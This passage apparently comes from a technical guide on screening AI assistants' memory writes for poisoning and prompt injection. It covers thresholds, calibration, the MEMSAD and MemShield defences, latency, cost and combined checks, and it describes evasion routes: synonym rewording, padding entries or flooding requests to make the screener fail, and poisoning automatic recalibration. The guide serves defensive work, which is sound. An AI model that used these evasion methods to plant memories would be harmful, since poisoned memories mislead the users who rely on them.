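Those odds depend on the base rate *p* and on the entry's score. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is among malicious entries than among harmless ones. Multiplying the odds before screening by this ratio gives the odds after it, which leads to the rule:

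flag if likelihood ratio > (cost of a wrong flag / cost of a missed attack) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) derives the same rule and points out that the likelihood ratio depends on neither the base rate nor the costs. If either changes, the operator can keep the screener and move only the threshold.

In the running example, (1 − *p*) / *p* is about 100,000. If a missed attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a wrong flag, the threshold is a likelihood ratio of 10. An entry at that threshold has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, but flagging it is still worthwhile because a wrong flag does so much less harm than a missed attack. If a miss is only 100 times as harmful, as it might be for a planted product recommendation, the threshold rises to 1,000.

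The rule applies to each entry separately, but the ratio of recall to false positive rate is an average over everything the screener flags. A screener with a good average can therefore still have a threshold that is too low. The operator can check this by looking at how many true and false positives are added each time the threshold drops. The table shows this for the detector that Jacob and colleagues trained, again assuming that it would do equally well on the example's memory writes.

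| Change in false positive rate | Extra attacks caught per day | Extra false flags per day | Extra false flags per extra attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% to 0.1% | 18 | 5,000 | about 280 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 22 | 40,000 | about 1,800 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 7 | 50,000 | about 7,100 |

All three changes are worth making if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong flag, but the operator should stop at 0.1% if a miss is 1,000 times as bad.

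The rule's weak point is the base rate, which is known only roughly. The Microsoft study of "Summarize with AI" buttons is consistent with base rates from 1 malicious write in 12 million to 1 in 1,200. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the required likelihood ratio would be 1,200 at the lower rate and 0.12 at the higher. With a required ratio below 1, the rule would flag even some entries that look more like harmless writes than attacks.

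The rule is therefore more useful for checking a threshold than for choosing one. In the running example, a threshold at a likelihood ratio of 100 is right only if a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a wrong flag, and an operator can at least consider whether that is plausible.

### What a score of 0.99 means

At best, a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of an attack only when malicious texts are as common in use as they were in the detector's training data. Jacob and colleagues, for example, trained their detector on roughly 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious texts. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) warns that such probabilities can lead to poor decisions when the mix in use is different.

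The correction is simple if the score is calibrated, meaning that 99 of every 100 texts scoring 0.99 in the training mix are attacks. The odds of an attack at that score are 99 to 1. Because attacks and harmless texts were equally common in training, the likelihood ratio is also 99. In the running example, the odds before screening are 1 to 100,000, so the odds after it are 99 to 100,000. An entry scoring 0.99 therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being an attack.

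The same calculation turns the cost rule into a threshold on the score:

| Cost of a miss, in wrong flags | Likelihood ratio needed | Score needed | Chance that an entry at the threshold is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.99999 | 50% |

A threshold of 0.5, a common default, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. In the running example, that threshold would be right only if a missed attack did 100,000 times as much harm as a wrong flag.

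Training on a realistic mix isn't a practical alternative, because 20,000 texts at the example's base rate probably wouldn't include any attacks. It might not help much anyway. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the balance of training examples has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce, so the adjustment should be made in the decision rule.

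Real scores are often badly calibrated, though. If PromptGuard's scores had been calibrated for an even mix, texts above its strictest threshold, 0.99988, would have been at least 8,000 times more common among attacks than among harmless texts. In the tests by Jacob and colleagues, they were only about 12 times more common. Applying the correction to these scores would overstate the chance of an attack by a factor of several hundred.

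The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) covers ways to adjust scores so that they match observed frequencies. This is hardest near the top of the scale. A threshold of 0.99999 is meaningful only if about 1 in 100,000 texts with that score is harmless, and confirming that would take hundreds of thousands of such texts.

### Setting a budget for false flags

A review budget avoids most of these difficulties because it requires no base rate, cost estimates or calibrated scores. Suppose the operator in the running example has one full-time reviewer, who needs 30 seconds per entry and can therefore check about 960 entries in an eight-hour day. The false positive rate must then be about 0.01%. The operator collects the scores of many harmless entries and sets the threshold so that only 0.01% of those scores exceed it.

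Jacob and colleagues recommend this approach for injection detectors. They choose a target rate, calculate recall and false positive rate at many thresholds, and interpolate to estimate which threshold would meet the target. They accept a result within 25% of the target and otherwise keep searching. The budget doesn't account for missed attacks, so a detector can meet the target exactly and still catch almost nothing, as PIGuard did on AgentDojo.

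With few harmless scores, it matters exactly which one becomes the threshold. A technique called split conformal calibration settles this with a formula. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), which looks for faulty stretches of data from a particle detector, uses it for a false positive rate of 1%. For a target rate α and *n* harmless scores, the threshold is the score at this position, counting from the lowest:

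(*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With scores from 999 harmless entries and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. The expected false positive rate is at most 1%, whatever the shape of the scores' distribution, if new harmless entries are exchangeable with the old ones. This roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information.

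A strict target also requires a large sample. For a target rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives a position within the sample only if there are at least 99,999 harmless scores. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across the samples the operator might have drawn. A threshold at the highest of 99,999 scores gives an average false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but about one sample in 20 gives a rate above 3 in 100,000. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a stricter method that controls the error for the particular sample drawn, with a probability the operator chooses. The stricter method tends to catch fewer of the cases the detector is looking for.

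Setting the threshold on texts that the detector saw in training is one of several mistakes that can push the real rate above the budget. A detector usually gives those texts more confident scores than new ones. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that people control through brain signals, measured the effect in a component that confirms commands. With a target of 5% false acceptances, calibrating on training data gave 9.1%, while calibrating on separate data gave 5.25%.

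The separate dataset also has to be large. Jacob and colleagues' held-out validation set has only about 1,000 texts. If half of them are harmless, a false positive rate of 0.05% corresponds to a quarter of one text, so the set is too small for their strictest target.

Some detectors can't meet a strict false positive target at any useful threshold because they give too many harmless texts the maximum score. The smaller detector that Jacob and colleagues trained, which is based on DeBERTa, had this problem. It caught 31% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but reaching 0.05% would have required a threshold of 1.0, where it caught nothing.

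A threshold may also fail on a different kind of text from the one used to set it. Jacob and colleagues set thresholds on data from applications and then applied them to ordinary chat, using one detector whose training data included chat and one whose training data didn't.

| Target, set on application data | Rate on chat, trained with chat | Rate on chat, trained without chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61% | 2.15% |
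| 0.5% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.38% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.32% |

At the strictest target, the detector without chat training had more than six times the intended false positive rate. At 10 million writes a day, that would mean about 32,000 false flags instead of 5,000. An operator who calibrates on emails and then screens notes from conversations could have the same problem.

### MEMSAD: a threshold in standard deviations

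*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) describes a screener for memory writes, based on the idea that the assistant will retrieve a poisoned entry only if it resembles a user's question. The screener converts the candidate entry and the user's recent questions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The entry's score is the midpoint between its highest similarity to any of the questions and its average similarity to all of them.

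To set the threshold, Gowda scores a sample of harmless entries and calculates their mean and standard deviation. The screener flags any entry for which:

score > mean + κ × standard deviation

The multiplier κ (kappa) controls how strict the screener is. Gowda mainly uses κ = 2 and calibrates on 50 harmless entries. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of harmless entries would exceed that threshold. The table compares predictions like this with Gowda's results for a store of 200 entries. In MINJA, one of the attacks, an ordinary user sends queries that lead the agent itself to store the poison. InjecMEM plants an entry in a single interaction, with broad wording that suits many questions.

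| κ | False positive rate if scores were normal | Observed false positive rate | Recall, MINJA | Recall, InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 5% | 100% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

In the main test, with 1,000 entries in the store and κ = 2, recall was only 40% on MINJA (4 of 10 planted entries), despite an AUROC of 0.914, and 20% on InjecMEM (3 of 15), with an AUROC of 0.816. The MINJA result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the gap between it and the 100% recall in the smaller store is hard to interpret.

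The screener flagged none of the harmless entries in the main test. Gowda gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0.4% for the false positive rate, based on 1,000 synthetic entries per trial. At the upper end, the example's assistant would wrongly flag 40,000 entries a day. Gowda also proves a more general but much looser limit on how far the false positive rate can be from its intended value. The limit is 9.6 percentage points with 200 calibration entries, and the same formula gives 19 points with 50.

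A given κ doesn't correspond to a fixed false positive rate either. When Gowda replaced the embedding model with a larger one, BGE-Large, the rate at κ = 2 rose from zero to between 9% and 14%. Raising κ to 2.5 removed these false positives but cut recall on InjecMEM from 80% to 60%. A company that upgraded its embedding model and kept the old κ could reject a tenth of its users' memories. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the new model's scores would avoid this.

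The score's false positives could also fall mostly on the most useful entries, because a memory should contain entries that resemble a user's frequent questions. Gowda's synthetic reminders and preferences may not show this. Attackers can also evade the score with synonyms. In Gowda's tests, replacing about four or five words per entry let 80% to 100% of attacks through without making the assistant any less likely to retrieve them.

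### MemShield: a threshold with a guarantee

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, apply conformal calibration to a language-model judge. They presented the system at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. It works at read time, on batches of four retrieved memories, after a cheaper check of the batch's metadata. The judge estimates the probability that each memory is malicious, and the batch's score is the highest of the four. For a target rate α and *N* clean batches, they give this bound:

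false positive rate ≤ α + 1 / (*N* + 1)

With α = 5% and *N* = 30, the bound is 8.2%. The system flagged an average of 9.6% of clean batches across 48 combinations of language model, retrieval method and dataset. In the conference abstract, Deshmukh and Das describe the results as within the bound, but this average exceeds it.

The theorem covers only the judge, so it may still be correct. The metadata check has its own threshold, at the 95th percentile of clean batches, so it should flag about 5% of them by itself. Adding that 5% to the theorem's limit for the judge gives a limit of about 13% for the whole system. The results with Mistral-7B, one of the four models, support this explanation. That judge gave many clean batches nearly the maximum score, so calibration set its threshold at 1.0 and it could never flag anything. The system still flagged 6.4% of clean batches, so the metadata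 check must have flagged all of them.

The Mistral case also shows a benefit of calibration. The calibrated threshold was 1.0, which shows that the judge is useless before any attack happens. A hand-picked threshold of 0.5 would instead have flagged many clean batches.

The rate also varied widely around the average and was above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations. Each combination had only 30 clean batches, so a single false flag changes its rate by 3.3 points. The slides recommend recalibrating with at least 200, which would lower the bound to 5.5%. That is still far too high for screening every write, because most of the bound is the 5% target, which more data doesn't reduce. On 10 million writes a day, a false positive rate of 5.5% would mean 550,000 false flags.

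### A filter that rejected everything

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* shows the risk of not calibrating the threshold on harmless entries. Its filter gives each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1 and stores only entries that score high enough. The score combines a language model's assessment with checks for dangerous code and known attack phrases. The test agent answers questions about hospital records, and the attacks try to make it confuse one patient with another.

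In the run that rejected all 23 candidates, GPT-4o-mini assessed them, and the scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, with a mean of 0.28. The memory contained no poison only because it stayed empty. The threshold would have had to be 0.4 or lower for anything to be stored.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same filter accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those were malicious. Every accepted entry had a score of 1.0, and every rejected one had a score of 0.4 or less. Any threshold between those values would have given the same result, and even the strictest possible threshold would have accepted all 54 malicious entries.

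Better calibration might have fixed the first failure, and the paper calls for testing the threshold on a mix of harmless and malicious queries. Calibration couldn't have fixed the second, because the filter gave 54 malicious entries and 28 harmless ones the same score. Later evidence also suggests the filter itself is weak. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on how agents form memories, tested it with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that it gave only limited protection.

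### How many harmless entries does a test need?

A screener that flags none of *n* harmless entries could still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *f*, the probability of seeing no flags is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which is about *e*^(−*fn*) when *f* is small. This probability falls to 5% when *fn* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Rate to rule out | Harmless entries needed, with no flags |
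|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

Any false flags increase the number of entries needed. With one false flag, the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 470,000 entries.

The entries also have to be independent. In *The Price of Safety*, the pattern search made 2,250 checks without a flag, but it checked the same 750 turns three times. The upper limit on the rate is therefore 3/750, or 0.4%, rather than the 0.13% that 2,250 independent checks would give. The turns also came from only five conversations, so even 0.4% is probably too low for users in general.

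Most published tests are too small to support a strict target, but a large operator has plenty of data. The assistant in the running example handles 300,000 writes in about 43 minutes. The operator doesn't need to label them all, because attacks are so rare that the share of writes the screener flags is nearly the same as its false positive rate. If it flags 10,000 of a day's 10 million writes, at most 100 of the flags can be correct, so the false positive rate is between 0.099% and 0.1%.

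This shortcut fails when the false positive rate is about as low as the base rate, because a large share of the flags could then be correct. Someone has to check them, but there are few enough to check. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about three false flags in 300,000 writes.

Measuring recall is harder because real traffic contains too few known attacks. The operator has to plant test attacks, and the same 3/*n* rule applies. If the screener catches all 300 attacks in a set of independent tests, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. Three hundred rewordings of one template provide much less evidence.

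### Keeping the threshold up to date

A threshold that works at first may fail months later, because users find new uses for the assistant and developers change the model that writes its memories. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites work showing that conformal calibration still holds in many cases where the data aren't exchangeable, but with a weaker guarantee. An operator can't assume that any particular change is harmless. The particle-detector study sensibly measured its false positive rate again on clean data taken weeks after the calibration data.

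Recalibrating on recent entries helps, but the operator has to decide how far back to look. A short period contains too few entries for an accurate threshold, and a long one includes outdated entries. Gowda derives a best length for MEMSAD's history, proportional to (σ/Δ)^(2/3), where σ is the spread of the scores and Δ is how much they drift at each step. If drift becomes eight times faster, the history should be a quarter as long. The formula assumes slow, steady drift, so after a sudden change, such as a new embedding model, the operator should recalibrate from scratch.

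Attackers can also exploit automatic recalibration. Suppose the operator resets the threshold every day so that the screener flags 0.01% of all writes, or 1,000 entries, and attackers plant 10,000 entries that all score higher than any harmless one. Recalibrating on that day's traffic would raise the threshold until about 9,000 of the planted entries got through, although the old threshold would have caught them all. When flags rise suddenly, someone should therefore examine a sample of the flagged entries before the threshold changes.

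### Thresholds for different users

One threshold for everyone can concentrate the false flags on a few users, as in the earlier example of the security workers. Similarly, the read-time filter in *The Price of Safety* dropped memories at different rates in different conversations. In each of three runs, it dropped between 3.5% and 4.0% of the memories it judged in one conversation, and between 0% and 1.0% in another. Five conversations are too few to show how common such differences are, but the difference between these two persisted across runs.

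One remedy is Mondrian calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each group. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) uses it because the ordinary conformal guarantee holds only on average. A memory screener could have one threshold for people who work in security and another for everyone else, each set to flag 0.1% of the group's harmless entries.

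The groups can't be very small, because a target false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless entries to set the threshold and about 3,000 more to check it. Collecting that many from one person who makes 5 writes a day would take more than two years, and by then that person's habits might have changed.

Separate thresholds also trade some false flags for missed attacks. If harmless security notes get high scores, the threshold for security workers has to be higher, and more attacks on them will get through. Because these workers are attractive targets, an operator may prefer to improve the detector on security text, or to ask the workers about flagged entries instead of blocking the entries.

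### Testing without blocking anything

Before a screener starts blocking entries, an operator can run it on real writes and only record which ones it would flag. The assistant still stores everything, so wrong flags don't affect the user. The records show how many entries the screener would flag, how the flags are spread across users and sources, and how the totals would change with a different threshold. A few weeks of records would also show some of the drift.

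Because the entries that the screener would have blocked stay in memory, the operator can see how they are used later. Blocking an entry would have been a real loss if the assistant uses it every week and the user never corrects it, but would have mattered little if the assistant never retrieves it. Tracking this use gives better evidence for the cost rule than guessing how much harm the average wrong flag does.

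The screener doesn't protect users during the test, so any existing defence should stay on. The test also can't show how blocking would change later memories, an effect seen in *The Price of Safety*. To measure that, the operator has to turn on blocking for a small, randomly chosen group of users, keep copies of the blocked entries, and compare the group with everyone else.

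## How much time and money does screening add?

A check adds from tens of microseconds (millionths of a second) to more than a second to a memory write, depending on the screener. The user notices this delay only if the assistant checks the entry before replying, and many memory systems write entries after the reply. In the running example, checking all 10 million daily writes with a small hosted language model would cost about $800 to $5,500 a day at the launch prices of two such models. If each user makes 5 writes a day, that is at most about $1 per user per year.

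### Does the user have to wait?

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, says an assistant can write memories "in the hot path" or "in the background". In the hot path, the assistant decides what to remember before it replies. The memory is available immediately and the assistant can tell the user about it, but the reply may take longer. LangChain's example is ChatGPT's tool for saving memories. In the background, a separate process creates the memories, which avoids delaying the reply.

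Several commercial systems write memories in the background. Amazon's service stores the raw conversation first and extracts long-term memories from it later, according to AWS's *Memory types*. Mem0, a memory service for AI applications, also made background processing its default. According to Mem0's *async mode default change*, an application that submits a conversation immediately gets a reply that the work is pending, although it can instead wait for the finished memory.

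Background writes are already slow, so a check makes less difference to them. Gowda reports that Mem0 takes about 3 seconds to process an entry. Vectorize, which makes a memory system called Hindsight, reports 0.5 to 2 seconds per batch, mostly for a language model to extract facts. BestHub's *AgentCore Memory's Philosophy*, a less reliable source, puts Amazon's service at 20 to 40 seconds. A check of 1.2 seconds would lengthen Mem0's processing by about 40% and Amazon's by 3% to 6%.

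Some developers deliberately delay the work further. LangChain's *Delayed Background Memory Processing* suggests waiting until a conversation goes quiet, because processing every message repeats work, wastes tokens and gives the model incomplete context. Waiting would probably also leave a screener with fewer entries to check.

### What background screening leaves exposed

If an entry stays out of memory until it passes the check, it may be missing when the assistant needs it. This rarely matters within one conversation, because the earlier messages are usually still in the model's context. But it matters if the user mentions a nut allergy on a laptop and, a few seconds later, asks for a recipe in a new conversation on their phone.

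The operator could instead make the entry usable at once and remove it if the screener flags it, but a poisoned entry could do damage before it is removed. A second of exposure may be enough if an agent reads an email, saves Dana's "new address" and writes to Dana in the next step, though it hardly helps an attack that has to wait weeks for the right question. Even after removal, part of the poisoned entry could survive in another one if the service merges new information with existing memories, as Amazon's does.

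A reasonable compromise is to let only the conversation that produced an entry use it until the check finishes. That conversation already contains the text, so this adds little risk. For the same reason, screening long-term memory doesn't protect the current session. Amazon's short-term memory keeps the raw messages, including any hostile email, and an agent can reload them even if the screener later rejects the entry.

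### How long does one check take?

*Send a SCOUT First* (2026), a study of how to choose between injection detectors, found that their delays span four orders of magnitude, from less than a millisecond for rules to on the order of a second for a language-model judge.

The table lists other measurements. Those from *Utility Under Attack* and Gowda concern memory writes. The others come from detectors for prompts and chatbots: *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), *Semalith v1.4* (2026), *Reflex-Guard* (2026), *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) and *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026). *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a screener that Uber runs on messages to and from its customer-facing agents. The 95th percentile is the delay that 95% of checks stay within.

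| Screener | Typical delay | Slow cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on a CPU | tens of microseconds | – | *Utility Under Attack* |
| Linear classifier | 0.13 ms | 1.4 ms (95th percentile) | *The Mirror Design Pattern* |
| MEMSAD's embedding comparison, on an Apple computer | 0.8 ms | – | Gowda |
| DeBERTa classifier, on an RTX 4090 GPU | 11.6 ms | – | *Semalith v1.4* |
| Text classifier, on an A100 GPU | 18.4 ms | 27.6 ms (95th percentile) | *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* |
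| Qwen3-30B giving a one-token verdict, on one accelerator | 19–25 ms | 77–104 ms (99th percentile) | Pal and colleagues |
| Logistic regression on embeddings, on a Tesla T4 GPU | 41 ms | 326 ms (99th percentile) | *Reflex-Guard* |
| Transformer classifiers, on a CPU | about 200 ms | – | *Utility Under Attack* |
| Small language model that explains its verdict | 293 ms | 370 ms (95th percentile) | *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* |
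| Llama Guard 3 8B, on an RTX 4090 GPU | 387 ms | – | *Semalith v1.4* |
| GPT-4o-mini, hosted | 1.2 s | – | Gowda |

Most of the typical delays are medians, but the GPT-4o-mini figure is a mean. Small differences between rows mean little, because the hardware, software and text lengths vary. *Send a SCOUT First* reports about 450 ms for PIGuard on a GPU, although PIGuard belongs to the same DeBERTa family as the classifier that took 11.6 ms. *Utility Under Attack* describes its delays as relative rather than absolute. It gives none for its hosted judges, because stored answers and waits from the provider's rate limits distorted the measurements.

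Gowda's 0.8 ms may also leave out the time needed to compute an entry's embedding. The accompanying formula counts only the comparison of that embedding with those of 20 recent questions. In *Reflex-Guard*, computing the embedding took up most of the delay. But a memory system that searches by embedding already has to compute one for each stored entry, so the extra time could still be close to 0.8 ms if the screener uses the same one.

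The amount of text a language model writes can affect its speed more than the number of parameters it has. The small model in the table is slow mainly because it writes about 36 words of reasoning before its verdict, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Uber's model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, but it writes only one token. The rest of its work is mostly reading the prompt, and about 93% of the prompt is the same in every request. The server processes that shared part once and reuses the result.

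The 19 to 25 ms covers only the call to the model, not the network or the rest of the application. The same Uber model had a median delay of 95 ms in an earlier comparison of candidate models, probably because that test included more of the serving system. Pal and colleagues also tried hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving delays kept these models from consistently meeting Uber's limit of 100 ms.

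### How many checks run at once?

The average number of checks in progress is the number that start each second multiplied by how many seconds each one takes. Ten million writes a day is about 116 a second, so if each check takes 1.2 seconds, about 139 are running at any moment. If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average, about 347 writes arrive each second and about 417 checks run at once.

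Small classifiers need far less capacity. The DeBERTa classifier in *Semalith v1.4* processed 435 prompts a second, in batches of eight, on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. If memory entries are about as long as the test prompts, one card could handle the example's busiest hour. Llama Guard 3 8B processed 4.3 prompts a second on the same card, so it would need about 81 cards.

Uber's model falls in between. One accelerator handled 50 requests a second, but at 30 or more a second, over 1% of requests took longer than 100 ms. Keeping each accelerator below 30 requests a second in the busiest hour would take 12 accelerators.

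Screening in the background also makes it easier to process entries in groups, because no user is waiting for a reply while a group fills. The small language model that explains its verdicts took 404 ms per text on standard software when it handled texts one at a time, but an average of 37 ms per text in groups of 32. Screening the example's daily writes would take about 47 machines running around the clock if they handled entries one at a time, and about 4 if they handled them in groups of 32.

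### Queues and slow checks

A background screener can put entries in a queue when they arrive faster than it can check them. Suppose the operator in the example pays for 200 simultaneous checks, more than the average of 139. Each check takes 1.2 seconds, so the screener can finish about 167 a second. During the busiest hour, 347 entries arrive each second, so about 650,000 are waiting by the end of it. An entry that arrives then waits more than an hour, and the queue takes about three hours to clear.

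The earlier choice about whether the assistant can use unchecked entries then matters much more. Blocking them means a new conversation starts with no memory of what the user said in the past hour, but allowing them gives attackers an hour before anything they plant is checked.

When the user is waiting, the slowest checks matter more than the typical one. *Reflex-Guard*'s logistic regression has a median delay of 41 ms, but 1 check in 100 takes more than 326 ms. At 5 writes a day, a user would have one check that slow about every 20 days. An agent that saves ten notes before replying has to wait for the slowest check, even if it runs all ten at once, and the chance that at least one takes more than 326 ms is about 10%.

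An operator can set a time limit on the check and have the assistant reply when the limit is reached, even if the check hasn't finished. The check then continues in the background, and the user loses only the confirmation that the assistant has saved the memory.

### What should happen when a check fails?

A check can also fail outright, for example because the model's provider is overloaded or the entry is too long. The system then has to let the entry in, reject it or try again.

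Letting an entry in when its check fails looks best on average. If 0.1% of the example's checks fail, that is 10,000 a day. If the failures are random, admitting the affected entries adds about one attack every 11 days, while rejecting them loses about 10,000 harmless entries every day.

But attackers can also cause failures deliberately. They could pad an entry until it exceeds the screener's length limit, or send so many writes that the provider starts refusing requests. If the system saves entries when the check fails to run, anyone who can make the screener fail can plant whatever they like.

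This kind of failure is also easy to miss. In an earlier version of *The Price of Safety*, the code recorded text as harmless if the check still failed after several attempts. In one run, this produced 2 of the 320 verdicts, after 149 rate-limit and server errors. Bhowmik's current code stops the whole run instead, which makes sense in an experiment, but a live assistant can't stop every time a server is busy.

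Rejecting every entry that the screener can't process could block many writes. Uber's system turns away prompts over its length limit before they reach the model, and these make up 2.1% of its traffic. The same share of the example's writes would be 210,000 entries a day, more than twice as many as a screener with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag. The share would probably be lower for memory entries, because most are much shorter than a full prompt. But a screener that also reads the surrounding conversation could reach its limit more often.

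For background writes, the safest choice is usually to hold the entry and retry the screening, so that a temporary fault only delays the memory. After a few failed attempts, the system can quarantine the entry as if the screener had flagged it.

Holding entries works only if the queue survives a crash and someone notices the failures. Neo4j's *Buffered (fire-and-forget) writes*, documentation for a graph database company's memory software, warns that the queue exists only in the running program's memory and doesn't retry failed writes. The software also records errors without interrupting the agent, so a developer who never looks at them won't know that memories are missing. Mem0's *add memories* says that the application has to request a status, which eventually changes to "succeeded" or "failed". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026)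 says that developers can rerun failed extractions. A screener could rerun failed checks in a similar way.

### What does a day of screening cost?

Providers of hosted models charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. For *N* writes a day:

daily cost = *N* × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

*Utility Under Attack* used several models as judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI launched GPT-4o-mini in 2024 at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025 at $1 and $5. An operator should replace these launch prices with the current price of the model it plans to use. The table assumes 10 million checks a day and uses invented token counts.

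| Type of check | Input tokens | Output tokens | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 500 | 10 | $810 | $5,500 |
| Verdict with a short explanation | 500 | 60 | $1,110 | $8,000 |
| Verdict only, with earlier memories as context | 2,500 | 10 | $3,810 | $25,500 |

If the screener catches 90 of the day's 100 attacks, the cheapest check costs $9 per attack caught, and the same check with Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $61.

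An operator with its own hardware pays for machines instead of tokens. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour, the 12 needed to run a model like Uber's would cost $864 a day, about the same as the cheapest hosted check. The accelerator bill stays the same when traffic is low, and it excludes the engineers who keep the system running.

### Why the share of spending is a better guide

The daily total of $5,500 is hard to judge without knowing how much the assistant already costs to run. It is a large sum for a small company, but it covers 2 million users at 5 writes a day each. If the number of users doubles, the screening bill and the assistant's other costs both roughly double, so screening's share of the total stays about the same.

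In *The Price of Safety*, checking every turn with the assistant's own model added 1.5% to the tokens the assistant already used to extract memories and answer questions. Bhowmik reports tokens because prices change and rate limits inflate delays. The percentage increase in cost was probably about the same or slightly lower, since the same model did all the work and the screener's one-word verdicts used few output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

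That share won't hold for every assistant. If the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and the screener on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.5% more tokens would add roughly 10% to the bill at launch prices. The share would also be higher for an agent that saves its notes directly, without first using a model to extract them.

### What more context buys

Longer instructions can make a screener more accurate. Pal and colleagues first gave Uber's model only a general description of each agent, and it classified 85.7% of test messages correctly. Adding a list of the requests and replies that the agent should allow raised this to 93.2%, and revising the list after studying the mistakes raised it to 95.9%. The share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked stayed at about 3.7%. The test covered messages to and from agents and excluded memory poisoning, so the gain for memory entries could be different.

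Adding instructions can make screening less accurate. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to the revised list, the model caught slightly more bad messages but wrongly blocked 8.2% of legitimate ones, and overall accuracy fell to 94.9%.

The cost of a longer prompt depends on what the operator adds. Instructions are the same for every entry, so a server like Uber's can process them once and reuse the result. Earlier memories differ for each user, so the model has to process them from scratch. In the cost table, adding 2,000 tokens of these memories makes each check nearly five times as expensive. But they can help expose a false fact, such as the wrong number of playlists.

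Uber's comparison of models gives another example of a small judge that blocks too much. Qwen2.5-3B had a median latency of 81 ms, compared with 95 ms for the larger model the company chose, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The larger model approved at least 99%.

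## Can cheap checks and source-based routing reduce false alarms and cost?

In theory, they can reduce both a great deal. Suppose the assistant in the running example screened only writes from untrusted sources, and a second check had to confirm every flag. False flags could fall from about 100,000 a day to about 100, and the screener would still catch about 77 of the 100 attacks. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes and that the source of each entry is known, and either assumption could be wrong.

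### Two ways to combine checks

Suppose one check has recall *r*₁ and false positive rate *f*₁, and another has *r*₂ and *f*₂. The system can flag an entry if either check does, or only if both do. The formulas for the combined rates are simple if the checks' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one check on an entry doesn't change the other's chance of making a mistake on it.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
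|---|---|---|
| Either check can flag | 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ |
| Both checks must flag | *r*₁*r*₂ | *f*₁*f*₂ |

If two checks each have 90% recall, with false positive rates of 1% and 2%, the results depend on how they are combined. When a flag from either check is enough, the example's assistant catches 99 attacks a day but raises about 298,000 false flags. When both checks must flag a write, it catches 81 attacks a day and raises about 2,000 false flags.

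The two checks have ratios of recall to false positive rate of 90 and 45. Flagging a write only when both checks flag it raises the ratio to 4,050. Flagging it when either check does lowers the ratio to 33, so a flag is then weaker evidence than one from either check alone.

The rule also affects how much computation the checks need. If both checks must flag an entry, the second examines only what the first flagged, about 100,000 entries instead of 10 million. If either check can flag an entry, the second must examine everything the first let through, which is nearly every write. In *The Price of Safety*, any of four defences could withhold something, and their token overheads added up. The language-model check on incoming turns used 1.5% more tokens, the one on retrieved memories 3.0% more, and all four defences together 4.5% more.

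### When both checks make the same mistakes

Errors are often correlated, because an entry that confuses one check tends to confuse another. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas that allow for this. When both checks must flag, the false positive rate becomes:

false positive rate = *f*₁*f*₂ + *c*

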